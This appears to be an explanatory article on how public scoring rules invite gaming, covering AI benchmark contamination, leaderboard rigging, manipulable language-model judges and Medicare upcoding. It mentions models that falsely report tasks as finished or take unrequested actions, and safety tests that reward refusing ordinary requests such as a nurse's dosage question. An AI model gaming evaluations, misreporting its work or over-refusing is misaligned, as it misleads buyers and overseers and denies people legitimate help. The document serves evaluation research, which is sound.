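# Public scoring rules and strategic gaming in AI evaluation

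## What a public scoring rule is and what counts as gaming it

A scoring rule is a procedure that turns measured features into one score. (Statisticians also use the term for a way of marking probability forecasts, which is a separate subject.) Lenders, universities, health-care payers and testers of artificial intelligence (AI) all use scoring rules, and people then use the scores to decide whether to lend, admit, pay or buy. Many scoring rules are public, so anyone can check a score. But a company that depends on its score can also study the rule and work on whatever the rule measures, sometimes without getting better at what the measurements stand for. AI developers face this temptation when outside groups test their models. So do the private insurers in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, because the government pays them by a published formula.

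Suppose a bank is choosing an AI model and scores each candidate on three features, which are the things its scoring rule measures: the share of programming tasks the model solves, the share of factual questions it answers correctly, and the share of harmful requests it refuses. The bank cares most about programming, so it multiplies these percentages by weights of 0.5 for programming, 0.3 for factual questions and 0.2 for refusals, then adds the results. A model with 60%, 80% and 90% gets 30 + 24 + 18 = 72 points.

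A scoring rule is legible when the scored party can tell from it which changes would raise the score, and by how much. For example, a developer who has seen the rule's weights knows that ten more percentage points on programming add five points to the score, while ten more on refusals add only two. A public rule can still be illegible. If the bank scored models with a large neural network and posted the network's parameters online, hardly anyone could work out from them how to raise a score.

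Most AI tests report the share of tasks passed and have no written weights, but their choice of tasks sets weights implicitly. A test made up mostly of coding problems, for example, puts most of its weight on coding. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the market around AI tests and treats each test as a weighted sum over six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (carrying out tasks with some independence).

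### Four things that can be public

People who call a scoring rule public may mean that any of four things is published. The first is the formula, meaning the features and their weights. The second is the set of test items, often with their answers. An evaluator who keeps some items from developers has a held-out test, and can use it to check whether a good public score generalises. The third is the grading code, which decides whether "0.5" passes when the answer key has "1/2". Closely tied to this code is the harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and attempt limits that testers use to run a model. The fourth is the results of every scored party, rather than only the numbers each company chooses to publish. If nobody publishes the full results, a developer can test many versions or settings and publish only the best, a practice called selective disclosure.

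Evaluators combine these in different ways. Arena, a website formerly called LMArena that ranks AI models by public vote, has made its ranking software public as *Arena-Rank*, but it releases only a fraction of the data it collects, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, cites an analysis of 24 leading language-model tests in which only four came with scripts for replicating the results. The academic project HELM began testing many models on a standard set of tasks because developers were reporting inconsistent, self-selected subsets of their scores, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026).

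### How scores arise, and what they are worth

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. A typical example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A tester puts each question to the model, grading code compares the reply with a reference answer, and the score is the share correct. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says benchmarks usually consist of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take human experts several hours. By May 2026 GPQA was saturated, meaning the best models scored so high that it could no longer separate them. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) notes that the test stays fixed while the AI system being tested varies. This allows fair comparison across years, but it also gives developers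 years to prepare.

A leaderboard based on human votes needs no answer key. On Arena, as LMArena describes it, two anonymous models reply side by side to a visitor's request, and the visitor votes for the better reply. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests similar to the Elo ratings of chess. The chance that one AI model beats another depends only on the gap between their ratings. If the ratings are *a* and *b*, the model rated *a* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), which is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 73% when *a* is higher by 1. The software looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. These ratings measure voters' preferences. A voter may prefer a reply because it is correct or because it is long and well formatted, and Arena has extended the method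 to control for style.

Some safety evaluations count bad behaviour. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, Arena announced an alignment ranking in October 2026 that looks at whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely report a task as finished. In other evaluations, raters mark a developer's published safety policy against a list of criteria, so the scored features are passages in a document. Still others test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and on these the developer hopes for a low score.

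A good result brings press coverage, capital and customers, most of whom can't judge a model's abilities for themselves. Eriksson and colleagues report an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) says the company advertised its o3 model with results on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. Dave and colleagues describe a loop in which funders put money into high scorers, which makes a high score even more valuable. Their simulation assumes this loop, so it is a reasonable account of the incentive but doesn't measure what a point is worth.

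Regulators have also begun to attach consequences to scores. Under the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, a developer need not bring in independent external evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One condition is that the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, so a developer can benefit from a low score. A report from JRC, the European Commission's research centre, proposes using safety benchmarks alongside measures of capability to identify models that pose systemic risk.

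Medicare pays private plans a fixed sum per member. If the sum were equal for everyone, insurers would do best by enrolling the healthy and avoiding the sick, so the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, uses risk adjustment to pay more for members it expects to cost more. It gives each member a risk score, a prediction of medical cost from age, sex and recorded diagnoses, with 1 as the average, and it publishes how much each diagnosis adds. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), an explainer from the US health-policy organisation KFF, reports that heart failure adds 0.336 for 2026. For a plan that receives $12,000 a year for an average member, that is about $4,000 before across-the-board adjustments. The formula has to be public because extra money can only make insurers welcome heart patients if they know about it in advance. But doctors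 record the diagnoses and the insurers, who receive the money, submit them; CMS does not examine the patients. In traditional Medicare, where the government pays for services directly, doctors have no similar reason to record every condition. The resulting gap is called coding intensity: how much higher risk scores are in private plans than the same patients' scores would be in traditional Medicare, whatever the reason. Congress's advisers on Medicare payment attribute $28 billion of extra payments in 2026 to it. Upcoding is narrower and means reporting more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than the patient's condition or care supports. CMS responds with a deduction that offsets average score inflation, called a correction factor, and with audits that check a sample of reported diagnoses against medical records.

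### Gaming and improvement

Gaming means raising a measured feature without a matching improvement in the quality it is meant to indicate. Score inflation is the part of a score that comes from gaming. Suppose a developer trains its model on the programming tasks in the bank, and the share the model solves rises from 60% to 80%. The model solves only 62% of new tasks of equal difficulty. Its overall score has risen by ten points, but one point reflects better programming and the other nine are inflation.

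Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish improvement from gaming by what each causes. Improvement changes both the score and the true quality, while gaming changes only the score. Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, an applicant who starts contributing improves. If skill leads people to contribute and contributing teaches them nothing, the same applicant games the rule. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to know what causes what to tell them apart. Intuition is a poor guide to this. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence against the intuitive idea that rewarding employees for punctuality raises productivity.

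AI developers' methods for raising test scores lie along a scale. At one end, the model has memorised the answers. This can happen when the training data contains test items or their answers, which is called contamination and can be accidental. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 check on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but no easy problems added later. At the other end is general improvement, where a developer finds a better training method and the model improves at most things, including the test.

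Targeted training, which uses material that resembles a test without containing its items, falls between them. Ten thousand algebra practice problems might teach a model algebra or how one examiner words questions, and they probably teach some of both. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) similarly contrasts a student who studies the material with one who perfects test-taking strategies. Targeted training can therefore be partly gaming, and testers can estimate the proportion by trying the model on fresh tasks.

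Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," expresses the general worry but overstates it. ImageNet, an image-classification test, was a target, yet the neural network that won on it in 2012 set off the deep learning revolution, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Making a measure a target spoils it to the extent that gaming the measure is easier than improving at what it is meant to test.

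The causal test establishes whether quality rose, not whether anyone did wrong, though the word "gaming" implies wrongdoing. Laufer, Kleinberg and Nissenbaum object that most work on the subject puts only the scored party under suspicion. They add a third player, society, which delegates judging to an evaluator that may have its own aims. Suppose a law firm favours golfers because golf goes with a privileged upbringing, and a strong student from a poor family takes golf lessons and gets the job. Golf doesn't make her a better lawyer, so by the causal test she gamed the interview, but Laufer and colleagues find her conduct defensible because the criterion was unjust. Grade inflation is the reverse case. Students and universities both like high grades, so the measure decays even if nobody cheats. In a study of 200 US schools, A grades rose from 15% of letter grades in 1960 to 43% in 2009. Miller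 and colleagues concede part of the objection, noting that "good" and "bad" here usually mean good or bad for whoever operates the system.

AI evaluators have interests too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Its customers include AI developers, whose models Arena also ranks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that developers gain from steering benchmark design towards their own strengths, and gain more as the stakes rise. If a developer lobbies for more coding tasks because its model codes well, the lobbying raises its score without raising any feature, so it falls outside the definition of gaming.

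Still, the golfer's defence applies to few cases in AI. A buyer who wants to know whether a model can program has a legitimate aim, and a developer who trains the model on the test's answers defeats that aim. Safety tests are more debatable. If a test counts every refusal as safe, a model earns a point by refusing to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a drug, and the tester is partly to blame when developers train models to refuse too much.

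### Why publish the rule at all

Keeping a scoring rule secret would make most gaming harder, but it would also make scores harder to contest. Laufer and colleagues give the example of "holistic review" in college admissions, a standard so opaque that a college can quietly favour friends of its trustees. Evaluators often cite gaming as the reason for keeping a rule secret, but this assumes that their interests match society's.

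Replication is another reason. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* calls for evaluations that give consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, so that other researchers can validate them.

Publishing a scoring rule can make evaluation more or less fair. People with the right contacts tend to learn a hidden rule anyway, so publishing it helps outsiders. But *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) cites work showing that unequal ability to game a rule leads to unfair outcomes, and a developer with a large computing budget can practice more than a developer with a small one. The paper itself, however, argues that an evaluator who doesn't yet know which features matter can find out by watching how people respond to a rule. Developers learn too, since it is hard to work on a weakness they haven't been told about.

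These benefits depend on publishing different things. Replication requires the items and the grading code, while the formula is often enough for guidance, and a buyer comparing products mainly needs everyone's results. The dangers also differ, because a model can score higher by memorising published answers but not by memorising published scoring weights. An evaluator could therefore publish the formula and the results but withhold the items, though outsiders would then have to trust that the questions are good.

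## How a developer responds to published weights

A legible scoring rule shows a developer where effort pays best. Economists have a short model of what follows.

The bank in the earlier example scores an AI model by summing *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ over its features, where *w*ᵢ is the weight of feature *i* and *x*ᵢ is its measured value. A developer can inflate feature *i* by *g*ᵢ points without improving the model. Each additional point takes more effort than the last, so let the total effort be *c*ᵢ*g*ᵢ²/2, where a higher *c*ᵢ means that the feature is harder to game. Each extra point of score is worth *b* to the developer, in sales or publicity.

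One more unit of inflation always brings in *b**w*ᵢ, while its cost, *c*ᵢ*g*ᵢ, climbs with the amount the developer has already done. The developer stops where the two are equal:

*g*ᵢ = *b**w*ᵢ / *c*ᵢ

Each unit of inflation then adds *w*ᵢ to the score, so in total:

score inflation = sum of *b**w*ᵢ² / *c*ᵢ

The weight is squared because a developer inflates a feature more when its weight is higher, and each unit of inflation also adds more to the score.

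Suppose the bank uses two features, a programming test with a cost of 1 and a factual quiz with a cost of 0.1, and *b* is 1. If both weights are 0.5, the developer inflates programming by 0.5 and the quiz by 5, and the score rises by 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 points. If the bank changes the weights to 0.8 for programming and 0.2 for the quiz, the developer inflates them by 0.8 and 2, and the score rises by 0.64 + 0.4 = 1.04 points. Among weights that add up to 1, the score rises least when they are proportional to the costs, at about 0.91 and 0.09. The bank may not want to lower the quiz's weight that much, since the quiz may measure something that the programming test misses.

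The model treats the weights as fixed, so it leaves out lobbying to change them. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling*, developers gain more from such lobbying when outsiders can more easily influence a benchmark's design.

### Differences between developers

Inflation can harm a ranking when developers differ in *b* or *c*. Suppose developer A's model deserves 70 points and developer B's deserves 68. If both face the same costs and value a point equally, each gains 2.75 points under equal weights and A stays two points ahead. Anyone who knew the size of the inflation could correct both scores by subtracting it. But if B can game at half the cost, or values a point twice as much, B gains 5.5 points and finishes on 73.5, ahead of A's 72.75.

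Such differences are likely, since a start-up looking for investors may value a high rank more than a company with established customers does. On leaderboards that rank models by pairwise contests, *b* also depends on who else is competing. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) describes a model in which developers divide their investment among several abilities to win as many contests as possible. Under the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses, a small rise in rating raises the chance of winning at a rate of 0.25 per unit when two models are level, but only 0.045 when they are three units apart. Developers therefore gain the most from slightly inflating a model's rating when its rivals are close.

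Developers also find different abilities easy to improve. Raman and colleagues give an example in which two developers are each four times as productive as the other at a different ability, and each invests only in its own strength. In data from Arena, they find that developers improve most where they lag but keep their particular strengths, while the top of the ranking becomes more crowded. Their model covers real investment but not gaming. Still, in a crowded ranking, a small difference in score inflation can swap two models of nearly equal ability.

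### Weights that allow for gaming

Ball (2024), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, asks which weights measure quality most accurately when everyone games. His model has the same costs as the one above. In it, one party can inflate its features, a scorer publishes a rule, and a decision-maker sees the score. If everyone is equally able to game, the decision-maker can work out the inflation and subtract it. If ability varies, a high value may reflect quality or skill at gaming, and the decision-maker can't tell which. Ball proves that when the decision-maker sees all the features, decisions become less accurate as the stakes rise.

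A decision-maker who sees every feature also has trouble sticking to a plan. Suppose the bank announces a low weight for the quiz to discourage gaming. Developers then game the quiz less, its results become more informative, and the bank is tempted to give them more weight than it announced. Developers can foresee this, so they game the quiz anyway. A separate scorer can prevent this by giving the bank only the total score. The bank can't recover the quiz result from that one number, so it can't give the quiz more weight.

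This only works if the bank is willing to take the score at face value. If the scorer cut every weight, scores would vary too little with real differences in quality, and the bank would scale them back up. So when the scorer lowers some weights to deter gaming, it has to raise others. The most accurate score therefore underweights some features and overweights others, compared with the weights the bank would choose if it could see the features. The scorer underweights a feature most when developers differ widely in their ability to game it, especially if the feature is otherwise precise. It overweights noisy features that everyone games to about the same extent.

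Giving the bank the best single score instead of both features can have only a small effect. One of Ball's examples has two features, here called programming and the quiz, that would be equally informative without gaming, but ability to game varies twice as much on the quiz. Solving his equations gives weights of 0.338 for programming and 0.285 for the quiz when the bank sees both features, and 0.350 and 0.273 in the best single score. (These weights need not add up to 1.) On a scale where guessing the average for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1, the error is 0.333 without gaming, 0.377 when the bank sees both features and 0.376 with the best single score. The single score therefore recovers almost none of the accuracy lost to gaming.

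With two or more features, a single score is nearly always at least slightly more accurate than full disclosure. It has no advantage if everyone games equally well, or if gaming makes every feature less informative by the same proportion. A bank that can commit to a rule in advance doesn't need the secrecy, because it can look at all the features and give each a lower weight. In the example, this gives an error of 0.375.

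In all of these cases the developers know how their features will count, but the buyer sees the features only in some of them. A leaderboard that publishes results for each test lets buyers choose their own weights, and so gives up the advantage of a single score. Ball also assumes that the ability to game is unrelated to quality. If the best developers were also the best at gaming, an inflated feature would be a sign of quality.

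### Rewarding what is easy to improve

Ball treats every response to the weights as gaming. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, assume instead that a lab responds with real work. In their model, a designer publishes a weight for each test item and a lab decides how much to spend on different kinds of training. The designer wants the lab's work to be as valuable to society as possible, after subtracting its cost and the risk that it won't pay off. For a single item the best weight is

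weight = value × *m* / (*m* + *r**s*)

where *m* is improvability (how far a given expense moves the result), *s* is the variance of the result and *r* is the lab's dislike of risk. If *r* and *s* are both 1, an item with an improvability of 4 gets 80% of its social value as its weight, and an item with an improvability of 1 gets 50%. Noisy items get less because a cautious lab is reluctant to invest in a result that depends on luck.

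In Haupt and colleagues' model, the designer should put more weight on items that are easy to improve, while in the gaming model the designer should put less weight on them. The advice differs because Haupt and colleagues assume that a higher result on a valuable item is a real gain. If the lab has only learned how an examiner words questions, their formula gives the most weight to whatever is easiest to game. A designer therefore has to know whether to expect real improvement or gaming before using either model.

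Haupt and colleagues estimated the value, improvability and variance of the items in OLMES, a collection of standard multiple-choice tests. To estimate value, they used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to take over and where they want to stay involved, and they used a language model to match each item to kinds of work. For improvability, they compared versions of a small model that had received different amounts of pretraining (initial training on large amounts of text), supervised fine-tuning (training on example questions with good answers) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). For variance, they compared copies of an even smaller model that differed only in the random choices made during training.

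Few items matched work that people want AI to do, and only 6% of the matches were to activities where workers would welcome AI both as a replacement and as a helper. Each of the 52 mathematics items in the comparison did worse on these measures than at least one general-knowledge item. Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve half of the items, reinforcement learning about a third and pretraining 14%. Items for which pretraining was cheapest typically cost 29 times as much to improve as those for which fine-tuning was. A plain average of all items therefore encourages labs to favour fine-tuning. After allowing for difficulty, HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the right ending for a passage, was about three times as noisy as MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

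These estimates show how a benchmark designer might proceed, but they are a poor guide to today's leading models. The models in the study had at most 4 billion parameters, and workers' wishes don't cover what students, consumers or safety researchers might value. Haupt and colleagues also rank items on each quantity separately and don't calculate a full set of best weights.

### How many tasks it takes to rig a leaderboard

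A weighted sum is only one way to combine results. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Training a model on a task's test data is like bribing that voter to rank the model higher. The price of the bribe doesn't depend on how far the model moves up, so the developer always has it ranked first.

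Gordienko and colleagues asked how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place under each of four ranking rules. Two of the rules rank models by their mean or median score. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on a task, averaged over all tasks. Pairwise majority requires the winner to do at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks. They calculated the answer for every model in two sets of published results: 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test. The table gives the median number of tasks across models.

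| Rule for combining tasks | MMLU subjects needed | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A developer can easily rig the mean by targeting the subjects where its model does worst. A model that trails the leader by an average of two points over 57 subjects is 114 points short in total. If it scores 40% on two of them, memorising the answers to both adds 120 points and puts it in first place. Under mean win rate, beating rivals by a wide margin adds nothing to the score, so a few perfect results can't make up for mediocre rankings in other subjects.

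The typical model is far from the top, though, and a close contender is the likelier threat. With training on at most five MMLU subjects, three of the 22 models (14%) could be first under the mean, two (9%) under the median and one (5%) under each of the other rules. Each count includes the model that is already first, so two challengers could take the lead under the mean, one under the median and none under the other rules, including mean win rate.

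Gordienko and colleagues also prove that choosing the tasks that take the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every case quickly. This gives little protection in practice, because ordinary optimisation software found exact answers for both benchmarks. They also assume that training on a task produces a perfect score and doesn't lower scores on other tasks, which makes rigging look easier than it is.

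With mean win rate, a model's result can change when other models join or leave the comparison. HELM began with mean win rate but, partly for this reason, used mean scores in its 2025 *Capabilities* leaderboard, even though mean scores are easier to rig.

### Agreement with human judges is not enough

A feature can also be easy to game because of how the grading works. Developers of automatic graders for written answers usually check them by comparing their scores with human ratings. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) call a grader statistically aligned if its scores correlate with human ratings. They call it strategically aligned if nobody can raise a text's score without adding relevant information, and if the score falls when information is lost. In the cost model, the correlation measures how good a feature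 is before anyone games it, but does not measure *c*.

Xu and colleagues tested graders that compare a text with a reference text, using seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They deleted every other sentence or reversed a review's verdict to test for lost information. To test for gaming, they added the same empty sentences to every text, rephrased texts with a language model, or exaggerated their claims, for example by changing "a reasonable approach" to "a groundbreaking contribution". Language models acting as judges agreed best with human ratings but could be manipulated.

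Graders based on mutual information, which measures how much one text reveals about another, resisted manipulation better. Rewriting an answer without new knowledge of the task can't increase the information it shares with the reference, so in theory padding and polish don't raise the score. This guarantee applies to the true value, which a grader can only estimate. Xu and colleagues also count a grader as passing when a manipulation produces no statistically significant rise in score, so their test could miss small weaknesses.

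### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) tried to measure how hard it is for people to game a rule and to use those measurements to build a better one. They worked with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyan lenders decide how much to lend from data about how people use their phones, and some borrowers have learned which habits raise their loan limits. The researchers built an app that recorded similar data. Regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid people for using their phones like a certain type of person, such as a high earner.

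They first measured the cost of changing each behaviour. In some weeks everyone received a flat payment, which showed how people normally behaved. In other weeks the app offered each person a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. If people change a behaviour by the reward divided by a cost *c*, then *c* can be calculated from the size of the change. The estimated cost, in US cents per action squared, was about 0.03 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one, which depends on someone else calling. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming twice as easy as those at the 10th.

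The researchers then fitted two formulas for predicting income, each using no more than three behaviours. The ordinary formula, fitted to people's normal behaviour, subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. For the robust formula, the researchers predicted how people would respond, using estimates of how hard each behaviour is to change, and fitted the formula to that predicted behaviour. It subtracted only 0.107 cents per text and added 0.542 cents per call. Based on the same estimates, the ordinary formula would lead an average person to send about 11 fewer texts a week, and the robust formula about three fewer.

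In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it classified as a high earner. Some people saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for their earnings. Among people who saw the formula, the typical error in payments was $3.68 with the ordinary formula and $3.48 with the robust one, a 5% improvement. Among people who didn't see it, the errors were almost equal, at $3.55 and $3.53. Across all the traits tested, the robust formula was 12% more accurate than the ordinary one when public and 1% more accurate when secret.

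Disclosing the formula made the ordinary version 17% less accurate on average across those traits, and the robust version 6% less accurate. Switching from a secret ordinary formula to a public robust one reduced accuracy by less than 8%. So a scorer who has allowed for gaming can publish the rule and lose only a modest amount of accuracy.

The evidence for these figures is limited. The income comparison with a public formula uses 90 person-weeks of data under the ordinary formula and 74 under the robust one. Phone habits explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so both formulas were weak predictors. People who saw the ordinary formula also made about 14 more calls a week, while the cost model predicts one or two, although the estimate is imprecise. The experiment is stronger evidence that the approach works than that the measured costs are accurate.

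Simpler methods did worse than the robust formula in simulations that Björkegren and colleagues based on their cost estimates. Leaving out the easily gamed behaviours discarded useful information. Refitting the ordinary formula each time people adapted brought it close to the robust one after about four rounds, but its accuracy then declined. The Nairobi method would be hard to copy in AI testing, since there are few leading developers and nobody can assign them random rewards. Expert guesses might be a rough substitute. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to predict how phone users would respond, and the costs implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs.

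### When disclosure makes gaming possible

The usual argument for keeping a scoring rule secret is that people would game a public one. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosure creates a serious risk only under certain conditions. People must be able to change the features being scored, and the change must be worth the effort or expense. The change must also raise their score without making them more deserving. And the features must be only loosely related to the quality in question, which leaves what Cofone and Strandburg call "wiggle room". They add that revealing an obviously relevant feature tells people little they couldn't have guessed.

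Most of these conditions fit the cost model. A feature that nobody can change has an infinite *c*, and a change that makes someone more deserving isn't gaming. Low rewards and high costs make *g* small but never zero, because the first bit of inflation has almost no cost in the model. Real gaming often has a start-up cost, such as hiring people to write practice questions, so a small reward may produce no gaming.

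The condition about loosely related features is the weakest. Cofone and Strandburg reason that a close correlation usually has an underlying cause that makes the feature hard to fake. In Kenya, however, the average battery level of a person's phone was among the best predictors but very easy to manipulate. Language-model judges also agree closely with human raters and can still be tricked. A close correlation in data from before anyone had a reason to game the score therefore does not protect against gaming.

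On another point, the cost model gives Cofone and Strandburg more support than they claim. A developer who doesn't know the weights will act on a guess. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 for programming and 0.2 for the quiz, but developers assume they are equal. They inflate programming by 0.5 and the quiz by 5, and the score rises by 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 points. Publishing the weights would cut this to 1.04, because developers would put less effort into the quiz. But if the true weights are equal and developers expect 0.8 and 0.2, publication raises inflation from 1.4 to 2.75. A scorer therefore gains from publishing the weights when they favour hard-to-game features more than developers expect. Uncertainty can still deter developers who dislike risk, as Björkegren and colleagues point out, and this is an argument for secrecy or for choosing tasks at random.

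AI tests meet most of the conditions under which disclosure does harm, since developers can train on almost anything and a high score is worth a lot to them. But every developer already knows that coding matters, so they learn little from its published weight. Publishing the coding tasks and their solutions does more harm, because it lowers *c*.

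## How insurers raise patients' risk scores in Medicare

The formula by which Medicare pays private insurers meets these conditions too. Insurers can look up what each diagnosis is worth, and they have a hand in which diagnoses enter the record. The sums are large. According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the yearly review by Congress's advisers on Medicare payment, private plans covered 34.9 million people in 2025 and received about $537 billion, not counting drug coverage. (Medicare Advantage is the official name for these plans.)

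### From diagnosis to payment

CMS's *Report to Congress* (2024) applies the formula to a hypothetical patient. He is 74, lives at home, and has both Medicare and full Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. In one year, hospitals and doctors give him eight diagnosis codes: one for diabetes with complications, two for heart failure, and one each for a heart attack, unstable angina (a dangerous kind of chest pain), a cough, a bruised hand and a sprained wrist.

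CMS sorts about 74,000 diagnosis codes into 266 condition categories and pays for 115 of those categories. The cough, the bruise and the sprain fall into unpaid categories because they predict little about next year's costs. Both heart failure codes fall into the same category, which counts once. Unstable angina has a paid category, but CMS ranks related conditions by severity and pays only for the worst, which here is the heart attack. That leaves three paid categories. The formula also adds an amount for having diabetes and heart failure together, because patients with both cost more than the two separate amounts combined.

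CMS (2023) published the coefficients in its rate announcement for 2024, and it will still use them in 2027. They differ between groups of patients. Heart failure, for example, adds 0.217 for someone in long-term institutional care and 0.537 for a disabled person under 65 with full Medicaid. For the man in the example, the sum looks like this:

| Item | Coefficient | Predicted yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
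| Man aged 70–74 | 0.626 | $6,512 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.186 | $1,938 |
| Heart failure | 0.406 | $4,220 |
| Heart attack | 0.493 | $5,128 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.183 | $1,905 |
| Total | 1.894 | $19,703 |

For an average patient, with a score of 1, the predicted cost is about $10,403.

CMS then makes two adjustments to everyone's score. It first divides the score by a normalisation factor, which offsets the general rise in risk scores in traditional Medicare since CMS estimated the coefficients. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) sets this factor at 1.079. CMS also takes off 5.9% as a correction factor. The man's score becomes 1.894 / 1.079 × 0.941 = 1.652. If his plan's base rate is $1,000 a month (the real rate varies by county and plan), the plan receives $1,652 a month for him. Without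 any diagnoses, it would receive $546. The heart failure diagnosis, including the addition for having diabetes as well, adds $514 a month, or more than $6,000 a year.

An insurer can also use the published table to see which other diagnoses to look for. If a doctor records that the man has moderate (stage 3) kidney disease, his score rises by 0.116, and by another 0.194 because he also has heart failure. Together these are worth $270 a month. Severe (stage 4) kidney disease would be worth $662. A fifth paid category would add a small bonus on top of its own coefficient, but a third heart failure code would add nothing. CMS tries to leave out conditions that doctors diagnose inconsistently, and it designed the categories so that repeating a diagnosis doesn't pay, but the first code in a new category still pays in full.

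Medicare sets each year's payment using the patient's diagnoses from the year before. To keep being paid for a chronic condition, an insurer therefore needs it recorded again every year, even if it is as permanent as an amputated leg.

### Why traditional Medicare records less

CMS estimates the coefficients by regression on about 29 million people in traditional Medicare, using their 2018 diagnoses and 2019 costs. The coefficient for heart failure therefore reflects the extra cost of patients whose records list heart failure. Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, point out that traditional Medicare pays doctors outside hospitals for procedures. A doctor who treats a patient's knee earns nothing extra by also recording the patient's mild heart failure. Hospitals have a stronger reason to record diagnoses thoroughly, because diagnoses affect their payments for inpatient stays.

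Because of this difference, Medicare can overpay a private plan even when every diagnosis is true. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have heart failure. Sixty have severe cases that cost an extra $5,000 a year each, and 40 have mild cases that cost an extra $1,000 each. If doctors in traditional Medicare record only the severe cases, the regression estimates that a diagnosis adds just under $5,000. People with mild cases are counted as not having heart failure, so their costs go into the base payment. If a private plan then enrolls 1,000 people with the same health and records all 100 cases, it receives nearly $5,000 for each of the 40 mild cases, even though the base payment already covers their costs. Medicare therefore overpays the plan by almost $200,000.

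This is score inflation by the causal test, because the extra codes raise the score without changing what the patients cost. But nobody has lied, and the plan's records are better than traditional Medicare's.

### How insurers add diagnoses

An insurer can look for more diagnoses long after a visit by doing a chart review. The insurer or a contractor reads doctors' notes for conditions that the doctor's office left off the bill and reports them to CMS. Often neither the doctor nor the patient hears about it. One large insurer suggested to Geruso and Layton that such additions make up about 20% of all submitted diagnoses.

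Some chart-review records, called unlinked records, don't identify the visit that the diagnosis came from. Insurers submitted 88.8 million of them in 2023, more than two for every member. CMS tried to match them to visits by patient, billing provider and date, allowing three days' leeway, and found no match for about 85%. From 2027 it will ignore diagnoses that appear only in unlinked records, except for members who have just switched from another private insurer. In its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), CMS expects this to lower payments by 1.53%. It equates a 2.48% rise with just over $13 billion in the same fact sheet, so these diagnoses are worth about $8 billion a year. Chart reviews as a whole bring in more, because diagnoses from linked records still count.

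Home visits are another source of diagnoses. An insurer can identify members who had a payment-raising condition on record last year but haven't seen a doctor this year, and send a nurse or doctor to their homes. The visit is cheap and satisfies CMS's rule that a diagnosis must come from a face-to-face encounter. In a notice on 2015 payments, which Geruso and Layton quote, CMS worried that these visits served mainly to collect diagnoses. Contractors typically carried them out, and the patient's own doctor might never learn the results. Insurers also reward members for completing a yearly health assessment, or charge them less for routine appointments, which gives doctors more chances to record diagnoses.

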